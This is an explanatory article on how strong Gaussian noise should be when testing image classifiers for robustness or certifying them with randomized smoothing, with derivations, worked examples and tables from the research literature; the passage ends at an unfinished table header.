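# How Much Noise to Use When Testing or Certifying the Robustness of a Classifier

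## Classifiers, decision boundaries and random noise

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph. It is robust at an input if its label stays the same when the input changes slightly. Many image classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs but not robust, and an alteration too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers add random noise to inputs to test whether a classifier's labels are stable. They also use noise to build a second classifier whose labels provably cannot change under any small alteration. Both uses require choosing how strong the noise should be.

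### Class regions and the boundary between them

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so each picture has 3,072 numbers. A picture from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, usually enters a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each number is a coordinate, and the number of coordinates is the dimension d. If every value lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), a picture is a point in a d-dimensional cube.

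A classifier divides this space into class regions, much as a political map divides a plane into countries. Most modern classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, accordingly write the border between classes i and j as the set of points where the two scores are equal. The decision boundary is where the winning class changes. Their measure of robustness at an input x is the length of the shortest perturbation δ that changes the label:

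$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x),$$

where f(x) is the label that the classifier returns. This length is the boundary distance.

A linear classifier with two classes computes w·x + b and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary distance of an input x is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (0.9, 0.8), then w·x + b is 0.9, w has length 5, and the boundary is 0.18 away.

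A deep neural network has no such formula. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. They instead use an attack that moves the picture step by step in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error, and they report the closest error it finds. A closer one may exist, so although r is a definite number for every input, researchers usually have only an upper limit on it for large networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) summarizes a whole classifier by its mean boundary distance, but a large mean can hide inputs that are very close to the boundary.

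### Two ways to measure a change

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of scale with two perturbations that each have an L2 norm of about 1.0. One changes a single value from 0 to 1, and the other changes 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Their L∞ norms are 1.0 and 0.03.

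The L∞ and L2 norms of a change differ more as more coordinates change. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with changes of up to 27/255 on every coordinate, a limit taken from the spacing between classes in the data. The largest such change measures 0.106 in L∞ and 5.9 in L2. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) follows a convention of multiplying L∞ radii by 255, so a printed radius of 2 can mean 2/255 in one paper and an L2 length of 2.0 in another. From here on, a length without a named norm is an L2 length.

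### Noise level and noise length

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that curve. About two thirds of the coordinates move by less than σ, and about one in twenty moves by more than 2σ.

The d random numbers form a noise vector. Each squared number averages σ², so the sum of all d squares averages dσ², and the vector's length is about σ√d. In high dimension the length varies by only about 0.7σ around this value, however large d is. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the length is 13.9, give or take 0.2. Practically no noisy copy of an image therefore lands near the clean image, and Ford and colleagues picture the copies as points close to the surface of a sphere centred on it.

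| Noise level σ | Noise length on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Noise length on ImageNet (d = 150,528) | σ in brightness steps (of 255) | Mid-grey values pushed below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 97 | 64 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 194 | 128 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 388 | 255 | 62% |

The noise moves an image much farther than a typical certified radius, the distance within which a proof rules out any change of answer. On CIFAR-10, noise at σ = 1.0 has length 55.4, which is also the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Certified radii are usually between 0.25 and 2. Cohen and colleagues tabulate them up to 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and up to 3.0 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, noise at σ = 0.25 is nearly 200 times as long as a perturbation of length 0.5.

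A noise vector of length 97 and a certified radius of 0.5 can occur in the same experiment because the noise typically moves the picture by only about σ along any single direction fixed in advance. The vector is long because it combines thousands of these small movements in unrelated directions.

Noise at σ = 0.25 already looks strong. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.20 in each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and about 0.23 in ImageNet, so the noise varies slightly more than the pictures do. A photograph at this level looks covered in coarse coloured grain, though the object in a large picture is usually still easy to recognise. At σ = 0.5 the size of the picture starts to matter a lot. Cohen and colleagues show a hummingbird that is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but hard at 56 by 56. At σ = 1.0 the noise pushes most mid-grey values outside the range that a screen can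 display, and the picture becomes saturated speckle in which, at best, large shapes with strong contrast are visible.

All of this assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Many programs first standardise a picture by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the noise is added after this step, σ is on a different scale. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardising in their main experiments. For one comparison with an older method, they used that method's preprocessing, which divides by 0.225 before the noise is added, so the σ = 0.6 they report there equals 0.135 on the 0-to-1 scale.

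### Testing and certifying

In a noise test, the tester makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the ordinary classifier on each and calculates the flip rate, which is the share of copies that receive a different label from the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a benchmark on such counts. For its noise sequences, they compare the label of a clean ImageNet picture with the labels of about thirty faintly noisy versions. Siedel and colleagues instead count the noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly. The two counts differ when the original label was wrong, because a flip may then correct it.

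Testing a classifier on noisy copies of an input estimates how often noise changes the predicted label, and the estimate applies only to the noise the tester chose. If the label stays the same on all of 1,000 noisy copies, the true rate of change is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A decision boundary may still lie very close to the input, in a direction that random noise rarely moves it.

A certificate closes that gap, though for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen and colleagues gave it, starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and defines from it a smoothed classifier g. At an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often over noisy copies of x. Nobody can compute these votes exactly for a neural network, so the method samples them:

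1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and takes the most frequent class as its guess at the winner.
2. It runs f on many more copies (100,000) and computes a lower limit on the winner's true share of the votes, with 99.9% confidence.
3. If that limit is above one half, it returns the class and a certified radius R, which grows with σ and with the winner's share. Otherwise it abstains.

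Adding noise lets random trials support a guarantee about perturbations that nobody tried. If the input moves by a small δ, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new distributions still overlap heavily. The votes can therefore shift only by a limited amount, for every δ of that length and any base classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the bound depends only on the vote share, σ and the length of the perturbation, not on the model's internals.

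The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g and does not make the base classifier f more robust. The decision boundary of f can be very close to x even when g has a certified radius of 0.5 at that point. In a robustness test, σ describes an external disturbance, so the tester can try ten values on the same network. In randomized smoothing, σ is part of the definition of g, so changing it produces a different classifier with a different accuracy.

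### Chance corruption and adversaries

Gaussian noise occurs in real photographs, for example in poor light, and nobody aims it. An adversary looks for the one perturbation that does damage. For a single input x with correct label y, random noise ε and a perturbation budget b, the two kinds of robustness are

$$\text{corruption robustness: } P_{\varepsilon}[f(x+\varepsilon)=y], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness: } f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le b.$$

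Corruption robustness is a probability, whereas adversarial robustness at one input either holds or fails, and a single bad δ makes it fail.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial or random perturbations deserve more attention. Siedel and colleagues focus on machine safety, where European rules require a risk assessment and engineers need a probability of failure. They treat adversaries as mainly a security concern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call the chance that a prediction stays correct under random perturbation probabilistic robustness. They consider it closer to practical needs, since many applications only have to keep the risk below some threshold. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, takes the same view. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise, a training method that aims for robustness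 to most perturbations instead of all. Ford and colleagues argue from a security perspective that a model which still makes errors on randomly corrupted images is already insecure.

The usefulness of a flip probability depends largely on whether someone can choose the perturbation. A failure that occurs once in a million random draws hardly matters for a camera on a production line, but it may be all an attacker needs. The noise in the test also has to resemble the perturbations the classifier will meet in use. A low flip rate under Gaussian noise is weak evidence of robustness to fog, for example. Only three of the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark are kinds of noise, and the rest include fog, frost and motion blur.

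Randomized smoothing uses random noise to defend against an adversary. The noise level σ only has to produce useful certificates and doesn't have to match any real disturbance, so a σ that is suitable for smoothing may not be suitable for a test.

### The choice of σ

Very weak noise can leave every noisy copy of a picture inside the original class region even when a boundary is near. Very strong noise can make a frog in the picture unrecognizable, in which case a changed label is not the classifier's error. Most noise tests assume, as Ford and colleagues state explicitly, that the noisy picture should keep the label of the clean one. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that the same kind of corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its severity, and they score classifiers at five severities instead of one. Smoothing can't avoid the choice of noise level this way, because σ is part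 of each smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for all inputs, whereas *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets it vary from one input to another.

The question is which σ to use for testing and which for certification, and how much each should depend on the input dimension, the distance between classes, the number of classes, how the base classifier was trained, and the individual input.

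## How strong noise must be to reveal a nearby boundary

The chance that noise moves a picture across a decision boundary depends mainly on the ratio of the boundary distance r to the noise level σ. For a single flat boundary, it depends only on this ratio.

### The flip rate for one flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance r from the input x, and let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight toward it. A noise vector ε moves the input a distance u·ε toward the plane. The rest of the noise is parallel to the plane, so the label changes exactly when u·ε is greater than r.

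The movement u·ε is a weighted sum of d independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is 1 because u has length 1. The standard deviation is therefore σ, whether the picture has three coordinates or 150,528, and

$$\text{flip rate} = P(u\cdot\varepsilon > r) = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The dimension does not appear. For a boundary at r = 0.5 the formula gives these rates:

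| Noise level σ | r/σ | Flip rate | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.04% | 7,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 480 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.3% | 131 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 18 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% | 9 |

Lowering σ from 0.25 to 0.1 makes flips about 80,000 times rarer. Raising σ above r gains little because the flip rate can never exceed 50%, as half of all noise vectors point away from the plane. Stronger noise also hides more of the image, so a tester looking for a boundary at distance r has little reason to use a σ much larger than r.

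### How many draws a test needs

If the flip rate is p, the chance that n noisy copies all keep their label is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, which gives the last column of the table. By the same calculation, if n draws produce no flips, the flip rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For a flat boundary, a limit on the flip rate is also a limit on the distance:

| Draws without a flip | Flip rate is below | A flat boundary is farther away than |
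|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.9σ |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.7σ |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4.0σ |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 5.0σ |

Stronger noise extends the test's reach more efficiently than extra draws do. Going from 100 draws to 10 million extends the reach from 1.9σ to 5.0σ, but a tester could get the same reach from 100 draws by making σ 2.6 times larger. To rule out a flat boundary within 0.5 using 1,000 draws, σ has to be at least 0.18.

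The limit on the flip rate holds for any classifier, but the limit on distance holds only if the boundary is roughly flat. If the neighbouring class region has a thin spike pointing at the picture, the tip can be very close even though almost none of the noisy copies land in the spike. The flip rate is then near zero, so a test without flips gives no information about r. A boundary that bends around the picture produces more flips than the formula gives.

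### Distance along a random direction

When noise is measured by its length, the amount needed to reach the boundary depends on the dimension. Suppose the boundary is flat, at distance r from the picture, and u is the unit vector perpendicular to it. If the picture moves along a random unit vector v, forwards or backwards, its label changes after a distance of r/|u·v|. When the dimension d is large, v is almost perpendicular to u, and |u·v| is typically about 1/√d, so the boundary is about r√d away along v.

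Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with any number of classes. For r = 0.5, the typical distance to the boundary along a random direction, r√d, is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has about the same lengths, which again shows that σ must be comparable to r before flips become common. The distance varies a lot between directions. Half of random directions meet a flat boundary within about 1.5r√d, and one in twenty within about 0.5r√d.

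Their theorem also covers what they call semi-random noise, where an adversary may choose the worst perturbation but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance to the boundary is then about

$$\sqrt{d/m}\; r.$$

Setting m = 1 gives purely random noise, and m = d gives an unrestricted adversary. An adversary who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard built a perturbation entirely from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was too faint to see, and the network classified the perturbed image as a pineapple.

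For curved boundaries, the proof needs a limit on curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits inside one class region, and use the smaller of the balls on the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. The condition is

$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

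where ζ depends on m and on the confidence required, and is close to 1 once m is at least 250 or so. The condition concerns pairs of classes, so sharp corners where several class regions meet do not violate it.

This requirement is severe for purely random noise. With m = 1, r = 0.5 and the dimension of CIFAR-10, the radius must be at least 7,680 even if ζ is only 1, while the cube of all possible images measures only 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the evidence that real networks come close to the √(d/m) rule is mostly experimental. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each, and found average ratios of measured to predicted distance between 1.00 and 1.10. The smallest subspaces in that comparison had m = d/100, so it does not directly test the case m = 1. In two-dimensional slices through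 the class regions, the boundaries also looked nearly flat, and curvature estimates from those slices met the condition for m of about d/1000.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, asked a question closer to a tester's: how strong must noise be to change the label with a given probability? For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, a linear classifier and a target flip rate p below one third, their bounds amount to

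$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; \frac{r}{\sqrt{1-\sqrt{3p}}}.$$

At p = 1.5% this puts σ between 0.35r and 1.13r. The exact value for one flat boundary is 0.46r.

They also replaced the curvature condition with a weaker one. Near the boundary point closest to the picture, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes, and the bounds widen as the gap between the planes grows. This allows kinks, which matters because many networks are built from piecewise linear functions. The boundary has to stay between the planes out to roughly the length of the noise, though, which is tens of units for r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The results still hold if the boundary meets this condition with high probability rather than everywhere.

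The same paper treats noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Only the noise's standard deviation along u matters, so noise confined to pixels that hardly affect the classifier's decision would not reveal even a close boundary. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet pictures and classified them with VGG-19, a standard image network. For most pictures, the scale at which 15% of noisy copies changed label was between half and twice r√d. It was higher for some pictures with large white areas, possibly because white pixels are often background.

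### When noise ten times longer than an attack changes nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that random noise usually does not change the label easily, even when it is ten times as long as a known adversarial perturbation. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10 and in two other datasets of small pictures. For every correctly classified picture, they computed the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, tried 256 perturbation lengths between 0 and 5 along it, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length, and counted a picture as susceptible if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

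The attack succeeded on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the median over nine of the networks. Among the pictures that the attack could flip, random perturbations flipped 0.17% when they were twice as long as the attack's, 2.6% when five times as long and 41% when ten times as long. For two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG-19, the attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of pictures, respectively. Random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's flipped 2.5% and 1.4% of those pictures.

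The explanation is again the ratio of r to σ. In high dimension, nearly all points in a ball lie close to its surface, so random perturbations up to length ℓ behave like Gaussian noise with σ = ℓ/√d. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as r therefore has a σ of only 0.18r. On ImageNet it is 0.026r. For a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues proved that the flip rate is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{d/2},$$

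which for CIFAR-10 and ℓ = 10r comes to about 1 in 10 million.

Their own results far exceed that bound. With 2,000 draws per picture and noise ten times the attack's length, the bound implies that fewer than one picture in 5,000 would show a flip, but 41% did. This is probably because the attack tries a single direction, so the length it records is only an upper limit on r. If the true boundary were at about 0.6 of the recorded distance, roughly half of the pictures would show a flip. In one of their examples, a picture of a cat, the attack needed a length of 1.94, while noise of length 19.4 (σ = 0.35) changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws. A flat boundary producing that flip rate would be only 0.61 away. So the noise test found evidence that the attack missed, either of a much closer boundary or of one that bends around the picture.

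Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, since the number of draws needed grows exponentially with dimension. This holds for noise of a fixed length. At a fixed σ, the length grows with √d, so the flip rate for a flat boundary at a given distance stays the same. They note that perturbations with a fixed L∞ norm need separate care for this reason. They also extend the argument to certification methods such as randomized smoothing, but it is weaker there because certifying the smoothed classifier g doesn't require finding the nearest boundary of f.

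Their theory includes an exception, in which the two classes fill two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. The chance that random noise of fixed length changes a label then does not fall to zero as the dimension grows. In high dimension, most points of a half-ball lie very close to its flat face, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√d. The component of the noise perpendicular to the face shrinks at the same rate, so r/σ does not grow. With a gap of fixed width between the classes, r stops shrinking and the label changes disappear. A modest margin can therefore make a classifier look stable under random noise while an attacker still needs only a small perturbation.

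### Inferring the boundary distance from errors in noise

Ford and colleagues used the flat-boundary formula in reverse. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, a flat boundary has to be at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise at that level has length 5.54, about 24 times as much. This removes most of the apparent conflict with the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, who stopped at ten times the attack's length. On ImageNet, a 1% flip rate requires noise about 167 times as long as r.

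To test the formula, Ford's group found the σ at which 1% of each test picture's noisy copies were errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on noisy pictures, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as a CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures altered by an attack (adversarial training). Most points fell close to the line for a flat boundary. The attack searched no farther than a distance of 1, so the comparison covers only nearby boundaries. Each plotted point is a median over a group of 50 pictures, so the results support the formula more for typical pictures than for any particular one.

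A picture of a panda shows how the inference can mislead. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the poodle region 0.246 away, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which an attack aimed at that class found an error. An attack free to choose any class found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. The share of copies that land in one class is evidence about the distance to that class, but another boundary may be ten times nearer.

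The formula is also less accurate for some training methods. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line. Its boundaries were farther away than the formula predicted from its error rate in noise, so a noise test would underestimate its robustness. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was a more extreme case. It had become more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to a boundary that is not close to flat.

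One result in their paper holds for an error region of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far most of the space can be from a region of given probability. But the result applies to the noisy copies, which are far from the clean picture, so it gives no limit on r for the clean picture.

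A tester can check whether the boundary is flat near a particular input by measuring the flip rate at two or three noise levels and computing r from each. If the boundary is flat over that range, the values of r agree apart from sampling error. If they drift as σ changes, the tester should not report r as the distance to the boundary.

Noise tests can also expose attacks that miss nearby errors. Several published defences, including JPEG compression of the input and random resizing, seemed to make networks robust because they deprived attacks of useful gradients, which indicate how to change the picture. Later work showed that the nearby errors remained. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise either, so a simple noise test, which requires only labels and no gradients, would have raised doubts early.

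### Estimating very small flip rates without stronger noise

Raising σ makes flips easier to observe, but it changes the quantity under test. Suppose a camera produces noise at σ = 0.1 and its maker wants to know how often that noise changes a label. A test at σ = 0.25 measures this only indirectly. The maker could compute r from the flip rate at σ = 0.25 and then apply the formula at σ = 0.1, but the resulting estimate would be very imprecise even for a perfectly flat boundary. If 23 of 1,000 copies flip at σ = 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.46 to 0.54, and the corresponding flip rates at σ = 0.1 range from about 3 in 100 million to 3 in a million.

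Rare-event estimation keeps the original noise and changes the sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 that writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score s that measures how close a noisy copy is to a flip. A natural choice is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class, so that s reaches zero at the boundary. The procedure then goes as follows:

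1. Draw a sample of noisy copies and choose a level of s that a fair share of them reach, say one in ten.
2. Starting from the copies that reached the level, generate a new sample from the same noise distribution, restricted to copies at or above that level. Small random moves can do this, with every move that falls below the level rejected.
3. Choose a higher level that one in ten of the new copies reach, and repeat until the level is zero.
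4. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

For the flat boundary at r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the levels are planes parallel to the boundary. One noisy copy in ten moves at least 0.13 towards the boundary, one in a hundred moves at least 0.23, and one in a million moves at least 0.48, almost the full distance of 0.5. Multiplying the shares from six rounds at one tenth and a last round at 0.29 gives the 3 in 10 million in the first table. With 1,000 copies per round, the seven rounds use 7,000 copies, plus the network runs needed to generate new copies between rounds. Plain sampling would need about 10 million draws for a good chance of seeing a single flip. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) covers rare-event methods for both neural networks and random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees.

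To get this saving, the tester needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. Copies in later rounds are made from a small number of earlier ones, so they are not independent and the 3/n rule no longer applies. The method can also miss an error region if s does not indicate that the region is near until the label changes, because the early rounds then discard the copies that would have led to it.

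Multi-level splitting suits a tester whose main concern is the failure probability itself, as it is in Zhao's work and PRBench, and who has a specific noise level to test. It is less suited to finding the nearest boundary, because an attack that follows the gradient usually takes much less computation. Noise with σ between about r/3 and r is then a useful check on whether the attack has missed something.

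## What the noise level does to a certified radius

A tester who assumes a flat boundary can convert a flip rate into a distance. Randomized smoothing applies the same conversion to the votes of the base classifier f to get a guarantee about the smoothed classifier g. This guarantee needs no assumption about the boundary because a flat boundary is the worst case. The conversion formula is easy to misread as a reason to use strong noise.

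### From votes to a radius

Suppose g uses σ = 0.5 and the input is a photograph of a frog. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, "frog" wins the first, small vote and then gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes in the second. The second vote needs new copies because a class may win a small vote partly by luck, and reusing those copies would inflate the estimate of its share. A standard confidence interval for proportions puts the true share of "frog" at 89.7% or more, with 99.9% confidence. This lower limit gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 0.63.

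In the general theorem, p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper limit on the share of every other class. If p_A is at least p_B, g returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B = 1 − p_A, which assigns all the remaining votes to a single class. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They found that one runner-up class usually gets most of those votes, although estimating p_B separately can matter when there are many classes.

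Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so a test on 10,000 pictures should produce at most about ten false certificates on average. The guarantee applies to the exact majority vote, not the sampled one. An attacker can choose a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the top two classes almost tied, and the sampled vote then often ends in an abstention.

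### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof assumes only that the base classifier f gives the winning class at least a share p_A of the votes at x. It then fixes a perturbation δ and finds the f for which that class would lose the most votes when the input moves from x to x + δ.

Any point z could be a noisy copy of x or of x + δ. The second is more likely than the first by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

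which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. To do the most damage, f should give other labels to the points where this factor is highest. Those are all the points beyond some plane perpendicular to δ. For a share p_A of the noisy copies of x to fall on the near side, the plane must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

Moving the input a distance ‖δ‖ towards this plane reduces the winner's share to

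$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same votes at x leaves the winner at least this share. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. If the procedure estimates p_B separately, the runner-up's worst region is a second half-space at the far end of the direction δ. Its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the distance at which the two shares meet.

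The same construction shows that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with these vote shares for which the perturbation changes g's prediction. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about f, such as how quickly its vote shares change around x.

### Why stronger noise does not simply give a larger radius

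The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) suggests that doubling σ doubles the radius. It would if the vote share stayed the same, but stronger noise usually lowers it. For one flat boundary at distance r, the share is Φ(r/σ), and therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(r/\sigma)\big) = r.$$

If r = 0.5, the flip rate rises from 2.3% at σ = 0.25 to 31% at σ = 1.0, but the certified radius stays at 0.5. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change its answers at any noise level.

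A second boundary makes strong noise costly. Suppose a class fills the strip between two parallel planes, and the input is halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. A noisy copy keeps its label if it moves by less than 1 in either direction, so the vote share is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1 and

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(2\Phi(1/\sigma) - 1\big).$$

At the centre of the strip, the true distance to the boundary is 1 at every noise level. The certified radius there is 0.96 at σ = 0.25, 0.85 at σ = 0.5 and 0.48 at σ = 1.0. From σ = 1.48 upwards, the class gets less than half of the votes even at the centre, so no radius can be certified for it.

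With exact vote shares, the certified radius R cannot exceed r, the distance from the input to the nearest boundary point, if the class region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). A convex region lies on one side of the plane that touches it at that boundary point, so it receives no more votes than the whole half-space on that side would.

Real class regions are not convex, and small pockets of error inside them can make stronger noise useful. Suppose these pockets are scattered evenly through the space, so that f mislabels 1% of noisy copies at every noise level. With no other boundary nearby, the vote share stays at 99%, and R = 2.33σ grows in proportion to σ. If the same pockets lie inside the strip of half-width 1, R is largest at a noise level of about 0.45, where it is 0.81, compared with 0.58 at σ = 0.25.

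### The limit set by the number of noisy copies

Weak noise has another disadvantage, which comes from sampling and applies even if f makes no errors. Even when all n votes agree, they put only a lower limit on the winner's true share, just as a noise test without flips puts only an upper limit on the flip rate. If α is the permitted chance of a false certificate, the lower limit is α^(1/n), and the radius cannot exceed

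$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies n | Largest possible R | Approximate σ needed to certify R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 0.26 |
| 1 million | 4.3σ | 0.23 |

Extra copies raise the limit slowly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. A million copies would have taken about 18 minutes and raised the limit only from 3.8σ to 4.3σ. Accepting a 1% chance of error instead of 0.1% would have raised the limit for 100,000 copies only from 3.8σ to 3.9σ. Cohen and colleagues round that limit up to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies.

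Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) plotted how the noise level σ affects the certified radius for one flat boundary, using 100,000 noisy copies of the input. At σ = 1, the certified radius grew with the distance to the boundary until that distance reached about 4, then stayed constant. When they held the distance at 1 and reduced σ, the certified radius fell towards zero.

The strip example shows how this limit combines with the loss from strong noise. The last column assumes 100,000 copies, with the votes divided as the true share would lead one to expect:

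| σ | True vote share at the centre | R from the exact share | R from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 99.99994% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 99.994% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 99.91% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 81.8% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

The best noise level here is about 0.3. With only 10,000 copies, it rises to about 0.35 and the radius falls to 0.87. The noise level and the radius scale with the width of the strip, so halving the width would halve both.

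How much the certified radius shrinks under too much noise also depends on where the input lies. For an input 0.5 from one plane and 1.5 from the other, the radius computed from exact shares is 0.497 at σ = 0.5, almost the full distance to the boundary. At σ = 1.0 it is only 0.32. The noise level that gives the largest radius also varies between real pictures, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses σ separately for each input.

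### Certified accuracy at fixed noise levels

Certified accuracy at a radius R is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. For comparison with its own method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports results for g with the same σ on every picture. The base classifier in these tests, from late 2025, first removes noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to reconstruct pictures from noise) and then applies a ready-made image classifier. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

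| σ | R = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
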